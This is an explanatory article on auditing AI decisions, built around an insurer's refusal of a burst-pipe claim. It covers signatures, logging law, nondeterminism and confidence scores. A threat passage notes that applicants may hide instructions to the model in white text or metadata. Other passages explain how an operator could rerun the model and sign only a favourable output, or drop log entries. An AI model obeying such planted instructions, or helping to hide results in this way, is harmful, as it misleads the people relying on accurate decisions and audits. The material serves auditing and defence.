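# Verifying that an AI output is correct: confidence scores, attestation and audit

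## What it means to verify an AI output

Verifying an AI output means gathering evidence about where the output came from and whether it is correct, in a form that an outsider can check. An output is whatever an AI system returns for one input, such as an answer, a decision, a document or an action. When an organisation uses a language model to make a decision about someone and that person objects, auditors, regulators and courts have to verify the output.

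Imagine an insurer that assembles a file for every claim (the policy, the customer's original application, photographs, invoices, letters) and passes it to a language model. The model returns a decision on whether the policy covers the loss, a short reason, an amount to pay and a confidence score, which is a number that purports to give the probability that the decision is correct. A homeowner claims $4,800 for water damage after a pipe bursts. The insurer refuses, she complains to the regulator, and an auditor arrives with the refusal in hand. The auditor could be asking any of three things:

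1. Is this the output the system really gave?
2. Did the declared model, in the declared version and with the declared settings, produce it?
3. Is it right?

It is easy to confuse proof that an output came from a particular model with proof that the output is correct, partly because "verified" can suggest either. Project VAIL's series of posts *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* uses "verifiability" for proof that an output came from the claimed model and "accuracy" for the output being correct, so under this usage a fully verified output can be false.

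### Genuine outputs can be wrong

Suppose the insurer's software signs each decision as the model returns it, and a valid signature on the refusal shows that nobody has changed the text since. The refusal cites the policy's flood exclusion, but that exclusion concerns rising surface water and doesn't mention pipes, so the output is authentic but wrong. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to sign the answers of models that customers reach over the internet. According to the paper, the signature ties a particular request to a particular answer, but it does not show that the answer is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions, or that a given set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produced the answer.

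Knowing which model produced an output does not show that the output is correct. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six known models on 3,780 auto, property and health insurance files, and between 20% and 26% of the decisions on whether to pay were wrong. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes the same distinction for a public agency that scores grant proposals with a language model. Its design relies on attestation, a signed statement made by something other than the model (here, trusted hardware) about what software and model were in use. The attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rubric processed the unaltered proposal, but not that the score was a good one.

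The model's identity matters because evidence about accuracy applies only to the model that was tested. If the insurer measured one version at 95% and the provider now runs another, the 95% doesn't describe the version in use. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers may silently put a new version behind an old name. Guan cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, in which 45.83% of the endpoints evaluated failed a test of the model's identity.

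Conversely, an output can be correct even when nothing about its origin can be shown. Suppose the auditor finds an unsigned sheet of paper, with no matching log entry, that calculates a payout of $4,300 from $4,800 of damage less a $500 deductible. The auditor can't tell who or what produced the figure, but can confirm it by redoing the subtraction. *ProvenAI* (2026) accordingly treats correctness as a separate layer, in which the final claim is checked against ground truth where one exists. Ground truth is the right answer, established independently of the system under audit, and the need for such an answer greatly limits where this check can be used.

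### What "correct" can mean

An output is correct if it agrees with a stated standard, and a single insurance claim involves several standards. One is factual: the auditor can look up whether the pipe burst while the policy was in force. The payout is a calculation. The insurer's rules may also require every refusal letter to name the clause it relies on and the deadline for an appeal. That is a specification, and a simple program can test the letter against it, but a letter that passes can still be wrong about coverage. Deciding whether an exclusion for "gradual seepage" applies to a pipe that dripped for two weeks and then burst means applying a rule to a case, which takes someone who knows how to read policies.

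*InsClaimBench* breaks each insurance claim into small true-or-false judgements, such as whether the customer disclosed what she had to, and builds up from them to the decision and the amount. The best accuracy on single judgements was 95.48%, yet no model got every judgement right in more than 36.90% of cases. Independent errors would produce roughly that drop, since a case contains about 23 judgements on average and 0.955 to the power of 23 is about 0.35. Some correct payouts also rested on wrong intermediate steps. An auditor who checks only the amount will pass those, and may be right to if the amount is all that anyone asked about.

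There are also questions on which competent people differ. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a US federal appeals court, decided a dispute between a contractor, James Snell, and his insurer. Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, a child was injured, and the parties disputed whether the installation counted as "landscaping", which the policy left undefined. The trial court consulted dictionaries and concluded that it did not. On appeal, Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that he spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on the point. The appeals court ruled for the insurer on another ground. Snell had denied in his insurance application that he did any work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy.

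If a model deciding that claim answers "not covered, because a trampoline is not landscaping", it reaches the court's result for a reason the court did not need. If nobody put the application in the file, the model never had the document that settled the matter. So the auditor has to say beforehand whether "right" means the outcome, the reason or both, and which documents the answer will be judged on.

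*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) calls an assertion "unsettled" when neither inspecting the object nor mechanically applying an agreed rule decides it. Expert judgment is an imperfect reference for such assertions. When claims experts reviewed a sample of the *InsClaimBench* files, the two pairs had agreement rates of about 91%, although their payout decisions matched the reference answers about 97% of the time. For an unsettled claim, an auditor can usually establish at most that the decision was defensible and that the insurer followed its own procedure.

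### Who could gain from a false record

In the burst-pipe case, the insurer is the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system and is under audit. A separate company, the model provider, supplies the model. The policyholder is the person affected. The auditor examines the evidence, and the regulator decides how to respond.

American insurance regulators are still working out what to ask for. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) began piloting an "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" in 12 states in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes the supplement as a common set of questions for gathering evidence about insurers' use of AI. It does not certify anything or create new law.

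Most of these parties have some reason to want a record that favours them. The insurer saves money on every wrongful refusal that goes unnoticed, and its records can end up in court. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* (2026), written by lawyers for policyholders, argues that software tuned to optimise payouts may strengthen a suit for bad faith. A provider could bill for an expensive model and run a cheap one. An employee who made a mistake could edit the file to hide it. Bicakci's list of threats includes applicants who hide instructions to the model in white text or a document's metadata, insiders who alter a score after the model has produced it, and operators who feed the model a filtered version of what the applicant sent. All of these apply to insurance with little change, with the policyholder in the applicant's place.

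There is some evidence that people manipulate records meant for accountability. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues on this kind of record-keeping. Most of those who had seen it change their organisation thought the change was for the better, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

### Why the same file can produce two decisions

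An auditor would naturally start by running the claim through the model again to see whether it produces the same refusal. The meaning of the result depends on how a language model produces text.

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and starts over. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

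| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software then usually draws a token at random in these proportions, which is called sampling. At temperature 1, this system denies the customer's request about one time in fifty, even though nothing about the customer has changed. The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so someone who fixes the generator's starting value (the seed) and everything else about the run can reproduce the result exactly.

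An operator can also set the temperature to 0, which by convention means always taking the most likely token. Outputs often still vary in practice, although this setting should prevent it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

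The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch's size affects the order of its additions, so the wording of one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. When He's team rewrote the relevant routines to add in a fixed order, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a separate speed test the fixed-order version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) also found differences when requests were sent one at a time, and traced them to caching, the reuse of stored work from earlier requests.

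These tiny errors matter only when the model's top two scores are nearly equal, because a last-digit difference can then flip the choice, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several models and processors and found it negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. For the insurer, this probably means that plain claims get the same decision every time, while borderline claims, the ones people complain about, may not. If the auditor's second run approves the burst pipe claim, that alone doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the first run. A second refusal wouldn't show that the first was correct either, because the model may have repeated its mistake.

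### Hashes and digital signatures

Two cryptographic tools recur throughout this field. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which Guan's protocol uses, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash. Someone who kept the hash of the refusal letter in March can check in November whether the letter they are shown is the same one.

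A digital signature links a file to a signer, who keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and the file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. In an attack Guan describes, an issuer signs a response and someone changes the text in transit. The recipient recomputes the hash, finds that it doesn't match the signed one, and rejects the response.

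Short messages can be guessed from their hashes. If the insurer publishes the hash of just "covered" or "not covered", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. Guan warns of this kind of guessing and recommends adding a nonce, a random value used once.

Guan notes that if the issuer is dishonest, a signature proves only that the issuer signed. Sampling makes this worse because the issuer can rerun the model and choose which output to sign. If a borderline insurance claim has a 20% chance of refusal on any one run, an insurer that runs it five times has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one refusal, and can sign that one and discard the rest. The signed refusal is a real output of the declared model, but the signature doesn't show that there were four other runs.

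### Self-report and outside evidence

The most important distinction for an auditor is whether the evidence comes from the model or from someone else. A model's confidence score and its explanation are both self-reports. The score may still be informative, but only after someone has tested its calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) describes running the same prompt twice, once normally and once after replacing an intermediate step inside the computation, and getting the same final answer by two different internal paths. A reasonable-looking explanation therefore does not establish how the model arrived at its answer.

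The operator's own documents belong in the same category. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls it "a disclosure, not a verifiable credential". *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls logs kept on an organisation's own servers "self-certifying", since whoever produces the log also controls the system that could change it. If the insurer signs such a log with its own key, later changes by others become easier to spot, but the log is still not outside evidence.

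Outside evidence comes from a source the operator does not control, such as a bank's record of a payment, the policyholder's own copy of what she sent, or a calculation the auditor repeats. Under the definition in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a claim that a third party can audit must specify the records it needs and who writes them. Outside evidence can also be false. The plumber's invoice dates the burst pipe independently of the insurer's log, but the plumber may be related to the policyholder and may have written a false date to help her.

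## Fixing the claim and the records needed to test it

The insurer will probably tell the auditor that its AI is accurate. Nobody can check that statement because it doesn't identify a model version, a set of decisions or a tolerable number of mistakes. Whatever the auditor finds, the insurer can reply that it meant something else. The first step of the audit is therefore to rewrite the statement so that evidence could show it to be false. Here, "claim" means the insurer's statement about its AI, and "case" means a request for payment, such as the homeowner's request for $4,800.

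### What makes a claim auditable

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, published in October 2026, Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when someone has specified four things:

1. the policy that the actions had to follow, in a particular version
2. which actions and which dates the claim covers
3. the records needed, with the name of whoever writes each one, all of which the auditor must be able to obtain
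4. the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The parties have to agree on all four before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise the insurer could choose the month with the fewest complaints, or an auditor who wants to find fault could choose the month with the most.

The paper's worked example is a firm whose AI agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues narrow this claim to external emails the agent sent with attachments in March 2026, and require that a signed-in person approved the recipient and the attachment beforehand. Three separate systems keep the records. The agent keeps its own log, a permissions server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs deliveries.

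The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one email broke the policy. In the example, one email went to a press address after somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the permissions server held no approval for it. This proves a violation only if the server's log is complete, since an approval could otherwise have been lost. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. For another email, the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The auditor reports the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict.

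Without a third verdict, an auditor would have to treat every missing record as proof of guilt or of innocence. But the emails are invented, and Zhao and colleagues have not tested how often their method reaches the right verdict on real records.

Most of the method comes from financial auditing. ISAE 3000 is an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts. Before accepting such work, a practitioner asks whether there are suitable criteria to judge by and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. ISA 315, a standard on assessing the risk of misstatements in accounts, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). A log of the insurer's decisions can contain only real decisions and still omit some. An accuracy claim also needs three things from financial auditing that Zhao and colleagues leave out: a threshold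 for how large an error has to be before it matters, a method for drawing a sample, and a check that the auditor is independent.

### Rewriting "our AI is accurate"

The insurer's statement could become this:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original statement | "Our AI is accurate" |
| System | One dated version of the provider's model, with the insurer's prompt number 17, its claims rules as of January and temperature 0 |
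| Cases and period | Every home water-damage case that the system decided from 1 January to 31 March 2026 |
| Standard of correctness | The model's decision matches the one that two adjusters reach from the policy and the application without seeing the model's answer; a third adjuster settles disagreements |
| Tolerated error | At most 5% of all decisions, and at most 5% of refusals |
| Records and writers | Case register (claims department), decision log (AI team), usage log (model provider), policies (underwriting department), applications (policyholders) |
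| Decision rule | Supported if both error rates stay within 5% even when every missing case counts as wrong; contradicted if either exceeds 5% even when every missing case counts as right; otherwise undecidable |
| Out of reach | Whether the reason the model gave played any part in its decision |

The entry for the system includes the prompt and the claims rules because a change to either can change the decisions even if the model stays the same. Existing documentation may well omit them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that a July 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, offers templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work.

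Correctness should be judged on what the model returned, not on what the insurer sent. If an employee catches a wrong refusal before the letter goes out, the policyholder is unharmed, but the model still made a mistake. An insurer that counts only final letters will attribute its employees' accuracy to the AI.

Refusals have their own error limit because the overall error rate can hide mistakes among them. Suppose the system decides 1,000 cases, refuses 200 and gets 30 wrong. Its overall error rate is 3%, but if all 30 mistakes are refusals, 15% of the people it refused should have had their losses covered. The 5% figure is a choice, and it is demanding because no model in *InsClaimBench* came close to it.

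The decision rule differs from the one for emails. The email rule tests whether *every* action complied, so one bad email contradicts the claim. But one wrong refusal doesn't contradict a claim that 95% of decisions are right, so the homeowner could be right about her pipe while the insurer is right about its error rate. To answer her complaint, the auditor also needs to write down a second claim, that her case was correctly refused under the policy wording in force on the date of the refusal.

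The rule also determines what happens when records are missing. Say the claims department's register lists 1,000 decided cases but the AI team's log contains only 960, and the adjusters find 30 errors among those. If the missing 40 decisions were all right, the overall error rate is 3%. If they were all wrong, it is 7%. The tolerated rate lies between the two, so the claim is undecidable. Had the adjusters found 60 errors, the rate would be at least 6% whatever the missing cases contained, and the claim would be contradicted. As long as the register still lists every case, an insurer can't get a false claim supported by losing inconvenient decisions. It may still escape a contradiction: if 40 of 60 errors disappear from the log, the possible rate runs from 2% to 6% and the claim becomes undecidable. (If the auditor checks a sample instead of every case, the rule also needs a margin for sampling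 error.)

### Which records to request

Few records can help show all at once that an output is genuine, came from the declared model and is correct.

| Record | Who writes it | What it can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter, from the policyholder's copy | Insurer | The output is genuine |
| Payment record | Bank | The output is genuine, where money moved |
| Decision log with full input, prompt, settings and output | Insurer's AI team | The output is genuine; the declared model produced it |
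| Attestation | Trusted hardware | The declared model was loaded |
| Usage log | Model provider | Which model the insurer called, and how often |
| Case register | Claims department | No decisions are missing from the log |
| Policy, application, photographs, invoices | Underwriters, policyholder, tradespeople | The decision is right |
| Results of appeals | Regulator or court | The decision is right, for people who complained |

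The decision log is the most detailed record but the least independent, since the team under audit writes it. A valid signature on the log doesn't rule out missing entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore recommends that each organisation name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

The insurer's bank keeps its own record of payments. Refusals move no money, so the decisions most likely to harm somebody have no outside record by default. One remedy is to send every letter through a mail system that the AI team doesn't run and that keeps its own list of what went out.

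The provider's usage log deserves more attention than it usually gets. If it shows five calls for a case in which the insurer logged one decision, the auditor knows there were four other runs and can ask what happened to them. The provider's log isn't neutral either, because the provider has its own interests.

The auditor should also be wary of configuration files. A file that sets the temperature to 0 and names the right model shows only how the system was set up when the file was saved. Zhao and colleagues make this point about their email agent. Its configuration included an approval step, but only a record of the run could show whether anyone had approved the emails sent in March.

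### What the law secures

The European Union's AI Act has rules on both logs and accuracy, most of which apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as evaluating workers or scoring credit, and systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The Act distinguishes the deployer, which uses a system, from the provider, which develops it (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

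The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other uses, the article doesn't specify whether a log needs the full input, the model version or even the output.

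The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no maximum error rate, but the declaration gives an auditor a written figure from the provider. The auditor can turn that figure into an auditable claim by specifying which cases and period it covers and what counts as correct.

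Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the providers' duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployers'. Six months is short for a dispute. If the insurer refuses a case in March and the auditor arrives in November, an operator that kept the log for only the minimum period could have deleted it in September. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law requires, so they may well have to keep them longer.

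None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A life insurer that introduced a pricing model this year and never significantly changed its design could avoid these duties indefinitely.

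The burst-pipe case would fall outside the rules even if it had happened in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance. The draft also excludes systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid or calculate the payout. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding but will probably become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act. Covering pricing but not claims is odd, since a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation may be worse off than one whose premium was too high.

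European insurers have other obligations. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance supervisor, issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI, and the opinion covers record-keeping. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* explains that the opinion adds no new requirements and doesn't extend the high-risk rules to all insurance AI.

Technical standards may eventually specify what a log should contain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists two that were unfinished as of September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, had been in final draft since late August, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard, was awaiting approval. Zhao and colleagues read several other drafts and found none that specifies which records would settle a particular claim. One draft, from the group that writes internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit log.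 They include the action the agent requested but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. An insurance log with similar fields could record that the system issued a refusal but omit the clause it relied on.

Canada's rules apply more directly to the insurer. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the federal financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to property insurers as well as banks and life insurers. It covers AI models, including ones bought from vendors. Each institution should keep an up-to-date inventory of every model that carries more than negligible risk, rate that risk, and review the riskier models more intensively. The inventory should include modifications to a model, which would help an auditor establish which version was in use in March.

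However, the guideline defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, and its examples are losses to the institution. An insurer gains from a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges. Institutions may count effects on customers when they rate a model, but the guideline's main purpose is to keep banks and insurers financially sound.

In the letter that accompanies *Guideline E-23*, OSFI also declined to say how often models must be reviewed or how closely development data must match production data, though companies had asked. When they asked about vendors who won't share enough documentation, OSFI made no allowance and left each institution to get what it needs. An insurer whose provider refuses is in a difficult position, so it has a reason to write access to records into the contract before it signs.

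An auditor can expect these rules to produce some kind of log, a declared accuracy figure or an inventory of models, depending on the country and the use. The AI Act's articles on logs and accuracy don't set a tolerable error rate or require a second writer, so the auditor and the insurer have to agree on those themselves.

### How access limits the audit

The auditor can use the listed records and the model only if someone provides them. An auditor with access to outputs alone can submit test cases, compare the answers with the truth and measure an error rate. They can also repeat a case to see how much the answer varies. But they can't tell whether the system they are testing is the one that refused the homeowner in March.

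Some providers also return the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. The auditor can use these to see whether "not covered" was about as likely as the alternative or much more likely, and so whether a second run that approves the case is surprising. The auditor can also test confidence scores that are derived from these probabilities.

An auditor who has the weights can compute the model file's hash, compare it with the declared one, and run the model on their own hardware. The insurer usually can't grant this access, because the weights belong to the provider. Staff-like access extends to internal messages, discarded runs, earlier test results and the people who chose the settings. An auditor with this access could discover that the AI team had known since January that the model misreads flood exclusions.

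Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than outputs. Their argument is strong when the concern is how a model might behave in untested circumstances. It matters less for checking decisions already made, because an auditor can't learn from a model's weights whether a flood exclusion applies to a burst pipe. To check those decisions, the auditor would do better to insist on the full case register and the right to choose cases from it. If the insurer picks the cases, the measured error rate will look too low, however much access the auditor has to the model.

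A reviewer with access is not necessarily independent. Burning Cost's *EU AI Act Insurance Pricing* (2026) points out that insurers assess their own pricing systems under the AI Act, with no outside auditor. OSFI wants model reviews to be independent but lets each institution decide which units or individuals do them.

AI developers went further in 2026, at least for safety. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce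 and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. A practitioner following ISAE 3000 would want suitable criteria before accepting the work, so these auditors may first have to agree on their own criteria.

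All these arrangements mainly address whether powerful models are dangerous and whether their developers control them. They don't require anyone to check a particular answer given to a particular customer. But the publication terms matter just as much in insurance. If the insurer may redact the number of cases missing from its log, a reader of the audit can't tell whether a claim was undecidable because 4 records were missing or because 400 were.

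## Where a confidence score comes from

Suppose the model's refusal of the homeowner's claim came with the note "97% confident". At least four calculations could have produced that number, and they can give different results for the same claim. The auditor has to find out which calculation the insurer used before testing whether the score is reliable.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per decision | What it measures |
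|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | A few extra tokens | Which number the model writes when asked |
| Token probability | Probabilities from the provider | Almost nothing | How likely the model was to produce this wording |
| Agreement | The text of repeated runs | Often ten runs instead of one | How stable the answer is |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | Little, once someone has trained it | How closely the internal state resembles those behind past correct answers |

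### Asking the model for a number

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to add a sentence to the prompt that asks for one. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, used the sentence "After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100." The insurer's model might then write "Not covered. Confidence: 97%".

The model produces "97" as it produces any other text, by picking likely tokens. It doesn't look up how often it was right on similar claims. If the temperature is above 0, three runs on the homeowner's file could give 97%, 90% and 95%.

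Stated confidence is popular because it works with any model, but the numbers tend to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

Small models do much worse. Cacioli asked seven of them 524 trivia questions: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. ("8B" means eight billion weights.) On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more on 91.7% of the questions, whether or not they were right. Two of them never stated less than 50% in more than 500 answers. If the insurer uses a model like these, a score of 97% on the homeowner's refusal hardly distinguishes it from any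 other decision. Cacioli tried only one short prompt for a percentage, at temperature 0, so a more elaborate prompt might do better.

### Reading the token probabilities

The insurer could instead have the software multiply the probabilities the model computed for each token in the answer. If "not" had a probability of 0.98 and "covered" had a probability of 0.99 after "not", the answer "not covered" scores 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%.

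This is the probability of a particular wording. Suppose the model can answer freely and its probabilities are:

- "Not covered": 45%
- "The policy excludes this loss": 30%
- "We cannot pay this claim": 20%
- "Covered": 5%

The software would report 45% for "Not covered", although the probability of some form of refusal is 95%. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with "Paris" and "It's Paris" as answers to a question about France's capital.

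Long answers also score lower simply because they are long. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give about 60%, and fifty give about 8%. Operators often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead of adding them, which gives 95% in both cases. According to Farquhar and colleagues, this correction has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

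An insurer can avoid both problems by forcing the model to answer with a single token. But the score is still the probability of a word given all the text before it, including any mistakes. If the model has already written "the flood exclusion applies", it will almost certainly answer "not covered", whatever the exclusion really covers.

A higher confidence score can even mean that an answer is more likely to be wrong. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and then on, without changing the weights. Higher answer probabilities were associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on.

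Temperature also affects the score, because a lower setting raises the probability of the top option. An operator that takes its confidence score from probabilities at a low temperature will report higher confidence for the same model.

In a variant called P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence score. This removes the problem of wording because the score depends on only one token. But it needs a second run, and a model that misread the policy the first time may well misread it again.

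All of this depends on the provider returning token probabilities. Most deployed models don't reveal them, according to Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

### Counting agreement across repeated runs

An operator without access to token probabilities can run the same insurance claim through the model many times and count how often the answers agree. If nine of ten answers are to refuse the claim, the score is 90%. Ten runs can't give a score between 90% and 100%, so an insurer that reports 97% from ten runs is not reporting the rate of agreement alone.

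Counting is easy when the only possible answers are "covered" and "not covered". For free text, somebody has to decide which answers count as the same. Farquhar and colleagues developed a measure called semantic entropy for this purpose:

1. Run the question about ten times at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and a second language model makes that judgement.
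3. Add up the probability *p* of each group. If the token probabilities aren't available, use the group's share of the runs.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, over the groups.

Suppose ten runs on the burst pipe claim produce ten differently worded letters, seven refusing the claim and three approving it. If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten runs. If the letters are grouped by meaning, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61, and it would be 0 if all ten refused. Entropy isn't the probability that an answer is correct, so if an operator turns it into a percentage, the auditor should ask about the conversion.

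The grouping can separate answers that agree. "The flood exclusion rules out this claim" implies "not covered", but "not covered" doesn't imply anything about floods. A strict rule, which requires each answer to imply the other, treats these as two meanings, so a model that rejects the claim every time will look uncertain if it only sometimes names the exclusion. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which their method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

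The score also depends on the temperature used for the repeated runs. At temperature 0 the runs will be nearly identical, so agreement close to 100% means very little. But if the insurer decides claims at temperature 0 and measures agreement at temperature 1, the score describes the model at a setting that wasn't used to decide the homeowner's claim.

A more serious weakness is that agreement can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. If the model reads "flood" as including burst pipes, all ten runs will refuse the homeowner and the score will be 100%. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and doesn't help with systematic errors.

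*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether semantic entropy could tell correct answers from errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a better score than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on repeated errors. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

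More capable models often repeat their errors too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in each run of the study. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models gave the same answer in all five runs on 92–97% of questions in an official law-school admission test, and that they repeated their few errors in all five.

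Reasoning seems to make agreement between a model's answers less useful for spotting its remaining errors. When Althoubi switched on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, the model made fewer errors overall, but the chance that two wrong answers to the same science question matched rose from 65% to 77%.

### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe is a small separate program that estimates from these activations whether the answer is right. To build one, the operator runs the model on cases with known answers, records the activations, and finds the probe weights that best separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

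Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Say the activations for the homeowner's claim are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the probe's weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. A standard formula, 1/(1 + *e*^(−1.1)), turns this into 75%.

The calculation takes very little compute, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an insurer that rents its model usually doesn't have. It also requires labelled cases, and a probe trained on adjusters' decisions will learn the adjusters' mistakes too.

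Probes can find information that a model's stated confidence lacks. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli tested six probes on Gemma 3 4B. Their AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence.

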